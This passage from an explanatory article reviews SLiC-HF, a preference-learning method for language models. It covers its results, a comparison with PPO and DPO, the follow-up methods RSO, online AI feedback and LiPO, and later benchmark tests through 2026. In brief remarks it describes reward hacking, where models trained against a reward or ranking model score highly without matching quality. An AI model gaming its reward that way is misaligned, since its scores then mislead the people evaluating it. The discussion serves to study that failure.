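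| Training | Average words | ROUGE-2 | Win rate over references |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 12.87 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 11.27 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight candidates | 28.3 | 12.69 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 11.58 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 11.48 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with ranking model | 38.0 | 11.92 | 86.21% |

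SLiC-HF did much better than further SFT on the best candidates, which suggests that the model also learns a lot from the worse summary. ROUGE scores fell slightly, which is expected when the model is no longer trained to imitate the references.

The 86.21% is hard to interpret because the same ranking model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. The score partly measures how well the trained model learned to produce outputs that the ranking model rates highly. Stiennon and colleagues had found that when they optimized a model too strongly against a reward model, people liked its summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. One precaution is to add a second model for evaluation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a system for training chatbot characters, uses a model that scores single outputs for reinforcement learning, but also evaluates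 the results with a pairwise model.

Sample-and-rank did no better than the direct variant when the reward model was the labeller. But the direct variant's summaries kept getting longer throughout training, possibly because the pairs came from other models. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a version of the direct variant from before its summaries became too long. The 82.92% result therefore also depended on a ranking model, although the direct variant's main attraction is that it can be trained without one.

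Using a larger model helped much more than using more candidates. The 11-billion-parameter model's win rate, again measured by the ranking model, rose from 62.3% after SFT to 96.1% after SLiC-HF. Increasing the smaller model's candidates from 8 to 64 added only 0.2 points.

Human ratings provide better evidence. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared four summaries for each of 100 posts, with three people judging each post. They chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and those from the SFT model and the model with further SFT 5% each. On a five-point quality scale, SLiC-HF averaged 3.82 and the model with further SFT 3.32. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, but it still did better when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. The researchers also call SLiC-HF the most factual system, at 96.6% to the SFT model's 94.9%, but that difference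 means little with only 100 posts.

### Comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues then compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's PPO model, which had about 6 billion parameters. They considered PPO too difficult to reproduce and tune properly, so they used OpenAI's published summaries. Raters preferred SLiC-HF with the ranking model 66% to 34%, a statistically significant difference, although its policy was only about one eighth the size of OpenAI's.

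That result compares two complete systems that differed in much more than their training algorithms. The starting models had different designs and pretraining. When raters compared the two SFT models, they preferred Zhao and colleagues' model 56% to 44%, though the difference was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF was also trained using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, whereas OpenAI's policy was trained using a reward model with about 6 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues say the two were similarly accurate, so this difference may have mattered less than expected from their sizes.

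When SLiC-HF used the 11-billion-parameter reward model instead of the ranking model, it led PPO by 56% to 44%, which was again not significant. Its SFT model had led OpenAI's by the same margin before either team used human preferences. The evidence for an advantage over PPO therefore comes from the version with the ranking model.

Differences in summary length further weaken that evidence. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 36.9 words with the ranking model and 38.4 with the reward model, compared with 33.0 for PPO. When Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, SLiC-HF and PPO performed similarly.

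Length had also helped PPO. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that it explained about a third of their largest model's improvement over SFT. Their reward model also undervalued brevity. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The bias is common enough that *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the test case for correcting reward models after training.

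### Memory and speed

SLiC-HF's practical advantages are better supported than the claim that it writes better summaries. PPO keeps four models in memory during training, all the same size in OpenAI's setup. SLiC-HF needs only the policy, because the ranking model has already labelled the candidates. If each model has 6 billion parameters, PPO holds 24 billion in memory and SLiC-HF holds 6 billion, which is the fourfold saving that Zhao and colleagues claim.

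The saving applies only to model weights. Training also stores gradients and other data for each network it updates. PPO updates two networks and SLiC-HF updates one, so SLiC-HF needs about half as much memory for this data. Sample-and-rank also requires training and running a ranking model beforehand. In these experiments the ranking model was 14 times the size of the main policy, so training it was probably the most memory-intensive step.

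SLiC-HF should also be faster than PPO. All its candidates come from the unchanged SFT model, so many machines can generate and label them at once. PPO must update the policy after each batch, 512 samples in OpenAI's case, before generating the next. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 GPU-days. Zhao and colleagues don't report a training time for SLiC-HF, so the size of the speedup is unknown.

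This approach is fast, but the candidates become outdated as the policy improves. Generating new ones partway through training might help, but Zhao and colleagues did not try it. When Liu and colleagues ran a second round of BRIO on new candidates, ROUGE-1 rose only from 47.8 to 48.0.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that SLiC-HF is more stable because it has no value network. A value network has to predict a summary's quality from its first few words, which would be hard even for a person.

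Reinforcement learning has since come to need less memory too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek method that removes PPO's value network. By the same count, GRPO with a reward model and a frozen SFT model would need three models in memory, so SLiC-HF would need a third as much memory for weights.

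## Preference-learning papers after SLiC-HF and later tests of the method, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the same month that Zhao and colleagues posted SLiC-HF, a Stanford team posted *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced DPO, another method for learning from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. DPO became one of the most popular methods of its kind, and later researchers usually compared SLiC-HF with it.

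### How DPO differs from SLiC-HF

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, a formula gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the SFT model's probability for each text and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward:

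$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The usual reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining terms into that loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

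DPO rewards changes in log-likelihood relative to the SFT model, while the ranking term in SLiC-HF compares the log-likelihoods themselves. Suppose the SFT model gives the better summary a log-likelihood of −20 and the worse one −10, and training moves these to −18 and −12. The difference has shifted by 4 in favor of the better summary, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked, although the worse summary is still about 400 times as probable. With a margin of 1, the SLiC-HF ranking term would still be 1 + 18 − 12 = 7.

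SLiC-HF's ranking term is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred summary's log-probability exceeds the other's by a set margin. DPO's logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, though the push weakens as the gap grows. DPO keeps the policy close to its starting point through the SFT model in its probability ratios, while SLiC-HF uses a separate loss term on a target summary.

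Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the same Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The researchers did not include SLiC-HF as a baseline.

### Three papers on where training data should come from

Both methods left open which model should generate the training pairs and who should label them. Zhao co-wrote three papers on these questions, all led by other researchers.

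- Tianqi Liu of Google Research led *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called RSO. Zhao was second author.
- Shangmin Guo of the University of Edinburgh and Biao Zhang of Google DeepMind led *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). According to its contribution statement, Zhao worked on the initial code and took part in discussions.
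- Tianqi Liu and Zhen Qin led *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), with Zhao seventh of twelve authors. It appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

| Method | Who writes the candidates | Who labels them | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, direct | Other models | People | Pairs |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SFT model | Ranking or reward model | Pairs |
| RSO | SFT model, filtered by reward | Ranking model | Pairs |
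| Online AI feedback | The model in training | A large language model | Pairs |
| LiPO | SFT model | Ranking model | Ranked lists |

### RSO: pairs closer to the ideal policy

Tianqi Liu and colleagues argued that the best training pairs would come from the optimal policy in DPO's formula, because training tries to estimate that policy. DPO's experiments used pairs from other models, and SLiC-HF could only use pairs from the SFT model. The optimal policy isn't available in advance, but the formula shows that it produces high-reward texts more often than the SFT model does. RSO approximates it by sampling from the SFT model and rejecting low-reward outputs more often than high-reward ones.

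1. Train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human comparisons, as in SLiC-HF. Comparing each candidate with one fixed SFT output turns its judgements into scores.
2. Have the SFT model write 64 candidates for each prompt.
3. Go through the candidates, keeping each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among those not yet kept. Repeat until there are eight.
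4. Split the eight into pairs, label them with the ranking model and train the policy on them.

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5, so a candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance of selection on each pass. With $\beta$ near zero, the method would rely entirely on the ranking model and keep only the top scorers, while a very large $\beta$ would make it keep candidates at random.

They also changed the SLiC-HF loss by dividing each likelihood by its value under the SFT model, as in DPO, and dropping the target term because it brought no significant gain. Several later papers call this normalized version SLiC.

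The main experiment tested each of three losses with each of three sources of preference pairs, using a 770-million-parameter policy. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying to requests for help taken from a dialogue dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The table gives win rates against the reference texts, in per cent, as judged by Google's PaLM 2-L model.

| Loss | Reddit: human-labelled pairs | Reddit: SFT pairs | Reddit: RSO pairs | Dialogue: human-labelled pairs | Dialogue: SFT pairs | Dialogue: RSO pairs |
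|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Normalized hinge | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

On dialogue, most of the improvement came from using the SFT model's own outputs, as SLiC-HF already did. RSO's filtering added between 1 and 3 points in every row. On Reddit, a simpler procedure came close to RSO. It put all 64 candidates through SLiC-HF's knockout tournament and scored 71.1 with the logistic loss.

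Human raters saw a larger benefit from RSO. With the logistic loss, they chose the RSO model's summary as the best of three 48% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on human-labelled pairs and 10% for the model trained on SFT pairs. PaLM 2-L had ranked the SFT-pair model second rather than last. On dialogue, raters chose the RSO model 31% of the time, the SFT-pair model 22% and the human-labelled-pair model 15%.

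The original hinge loss scored lowest in every column of the table. But on Reddit it had the highest win rate of the three losses under the ranking model, whatever the source of the pairs. Tianqi Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning high scores without equally high quality. A separate reward model for evaluation also favoured the original hinge loss, but they trained it on the same human comparisons, so it may share the ranking model's biases.

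### Online AI feedback: pairs from the model in training

RSO's candidates, like SLiC-HF's, become outdated as the policy changes. Winata and colleagues (2024) therefore classify RSO as an offline method in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. Guo and colleagues wanted pairs that reflect the current policy. Having people label new outputs throughout training would cost too much, so they used a language model to label them.

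1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A larger language model reads both and picks the better one. It sees them in both orders, and the method averages the results, because models can favour whichever response comes first.
3. The policy updates on this pair, and the next pair comes from the updated policy.

The third step works with any pairwise loss. Guo and colleagues tried DPO, normalized SLiC and IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of PaLM 2 in the study, and the labeller was PaLM 2-L. For comparison, they trained offline versions of the three methods on existing human-labelled pairs.

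On Reddit summaries, raters preferred online SLiC to offline SLiC 71% to 2%, with ties making up the rest. They also preferred the online versions of DPO (64% to 8%) and IPO (65% to 4%). Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO kept improving. When raters compared four methods at once, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%.

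The online versions in these comparisons had both fresh responses and a different labeller, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A further test suggests that the labeller mattered greatly. On Reddit, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with PaLM 2-L as labeller, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro. So fresh responses were not enough to beat older human judgements when the labeller was weak. On the dialogue task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy with the weaker PaLM 2-XS as labeller still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

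Part of the gain may come from a small model learning from a much larger one. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* questions more broadly whether the reinforcement learning stage is worth its complexity when AI provides the feedback.

A language model labeller is also easier to redirect than a trained reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted the labeller to prefer helpful and very short answers, average length on the dialogue task fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the SFT model's 3.19. Without such an instruction, the method tended to produce much longer responses than competing methods, but on Reddit its responses were still rated higher than others of similar length.

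### LiPO: ranked lists in place of pairs

The next change was to the form of the data, from pairs of responses to whole lists. Splitting eight responses to a prompt into pairs discards information about where each one ranks among the eight. Liu, Qin and colleagues add that most methods ignore how much better one response is than another. These methods treat three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

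LiPO borrows from research on search engines, which also have to put a list of results in order. The SFT model writes eight responses, and the ranking model compares each with every other. A response's label $\psi$ is its average probability of winning. Its score $s$ is the same quantity that DPO uses, $\beta$ times the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the SFT model. The version that worked best, LiPO-λ, minimizes

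$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau_i$ is the response's current rank according to the policy. Without the weight $\Delta_{ij}$, this is the DPO loss summed over all pairs in the list.

The first factor gives more weight to pairs with very different labels. A pair labelled 0.99 and 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one labelled 0.51 and 0.49 at the same ranks. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. If the policy ranks two responses first and eighth, the pair counts about 38 times as much as if it had ranked them seventh and eighth.

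With PaLM 2-L as judge, LiPO-λ won 47.9% of comparisons with the reference responses on dialogue, against 44.8% for DPO and 42.1% for normalized SLiC. On Reddit, LiPO-λ won 68.3%, DPO 67.1% and normalized SLiC 67.2%, with margins of error of about 1.1 points, so these results are weak evidence that LiPO-λ is better. The abstract's claim that LiPO-λ beats DPO and SLiC "by a clear margin" fits the dialogue result better than the Reddit result.

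Human raters compared LiPO-λ with two forms of DPO but not with SLiC. They chose LiPO-λ most often on both tasks, 40% of the time on Reddit, against 19% and 16% for the two forms of DPO, and 27% of the time on dialogue, against 20% for each. In a third test, which used responses that people had ranked directly, LiPO-λ scored 27.1% and DPO 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 validation prompts.

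Longer lists helped most of the methods, including ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs in a list, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Longer lists also need more labelling, because the number of comparisons rises with the square of the list's length. LiPO is an offline method, and Liu, Qin and colleagues suggest, as future work, drawing the lists from the policy being trained.

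### Tests by other researchers

The most informative outside test of SLiC-HF comes from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on a rival method. Meng and colleagues compared their own loss with eight others, including the original unnormalized SLiC-HF loss, on chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same training pairs for all the losses and tuned each one's settings. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the model's answers to its own on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length.

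| Starting model | Before preference training | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 26.9 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF improved every model but trailed DPO in all but one comparison. The exception was Mistral-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, where SLiC-HF scored 18.9% and DPO 16.3%. The comparison tests only the loss, since it did not use SLiC-HF's own procedure for sampling and ranking candidates. For the Instruct models, though, the preference pairs did come from the starting model, and a separate ranking model labelled them.

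Length is a likely reason for the gap. Total likelihood falls with length, so when the preferred answer is longer, a loss based on total likelihood has to raise the probability of long texts. SimPO avoids this by using the average log-likelihood per token. Without that averaging, SimPO's score on Mistral-Base fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, close to SLiC-HF's. DPO partly offsets the effect of length by dividing by the SFT model's likelihood. SLiC had not needed length normalization for summaries, perhaps because summaries vary less in length than chatbot answers.

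But length cannot be the whole explanation, because RRHF, another hinge-based method, uses the average per token and still scored only 11.6% on Mistral-Base. Unlike SLiC-HF and SimPO, RRHF has no margin.

The hinge itself does not seem to be at fault. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, SLiC and IPO belong to one family of losses. Each is a function of the same quantity, the change in the gap between the two outputs since SFT:

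$$\rho = \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

DPO uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$, SLiC uses $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)$ and IPO uses $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$. All three are standard losses for training a classifier, which here distinguishes the better output from the worse. In theory, minimizing any of them gives the same policy as training a reward model with that loss and then solving the RLHF objective exactly.

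The losses differ in how strongly they constrain the policy. If people always prefer one output to another, the logistic loss widens the gap between them without limit, while the hinge loss stops at $1/\beta$. Tang and colleagues found that each loss needed its own value of $\beta$, but that after tuning they performed similarly on a summarization task.

That result applies to the normalized version of SLiC without the target term, so it does not contradict the SimPO comparison. In the RSO experiments, normalizing the hinge loss brought it close to DPO, which is consistent with both results. But normalizing requires the SFT model's likelihoods, and Meng and colleagues found that doing without them saved about 20% of DPO's running time and 10% of its peak memory.

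Later tests of "SLiC" also change the original margin of 1. The margin in the normalized loss is $1/\beta$, which is 20 in the RSO and LiPO experiments and 500 in the online feedback experiments. Few pairs would reach a margin of 500, so the hinge probably had little effect there.

### SLiC-HF and offline training by 2026

Later papers use SLiC-HF mainly as a point of comparison. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) includes it among its baselines. *RePO* (2025) restates the SLiC-HF loss with the preferred output as the target, as Meng and colleagues had done.

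*SLIME* (2026) compares a new loss only with DPO and SimPO, not with SLiC-HF. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it found that DPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 11.1 to 7.6. Meng and colleagues had found the reverse order, which is a reason for caution about rankings of these methods.

The larger debate is about offline training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online methods often did better, but argues that offline methods still deserve study. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness of offline methods to their fixed set of comparisons, which may not include the mistakes the model makes once training has changed it. Guo and colleagues had tried to solve this problem.

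Wenbo Zhang of the University of California, Irvine, gives a different explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). In controlled experiments on versions of DPO that repeatedly generate and label new pairs, Zhang found that a key part of their advantage came from the separate preference model that labels the pairs. Zhang therefore proposes training such a model first and then using its judgements to train the policy offline. SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant and RSO also depend on a separate ranking model, so this finding favours them over training directly on human-labelled pairs.

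None of this shows how SLiC-HF compares with reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues did not test PPO, and Guo and colleagues compared RLHF only with DPO. The only direct comparison found so far is the original one with OpenAI's summaries.

Evidence about which methods leading laboratories use is patchy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many well-known projects have relied on a simpler kind of rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best outputs and the language model then trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Its examples include OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023 or before. Among the 2026 systems mentioned earlier, Nanbeige4.1-3B and CharacterFlywheel use reinforcement learning with reward models. There are no known reports of products trained with SLiC-HF, or known preference-learning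 papers by Zhao newer than LiPO.
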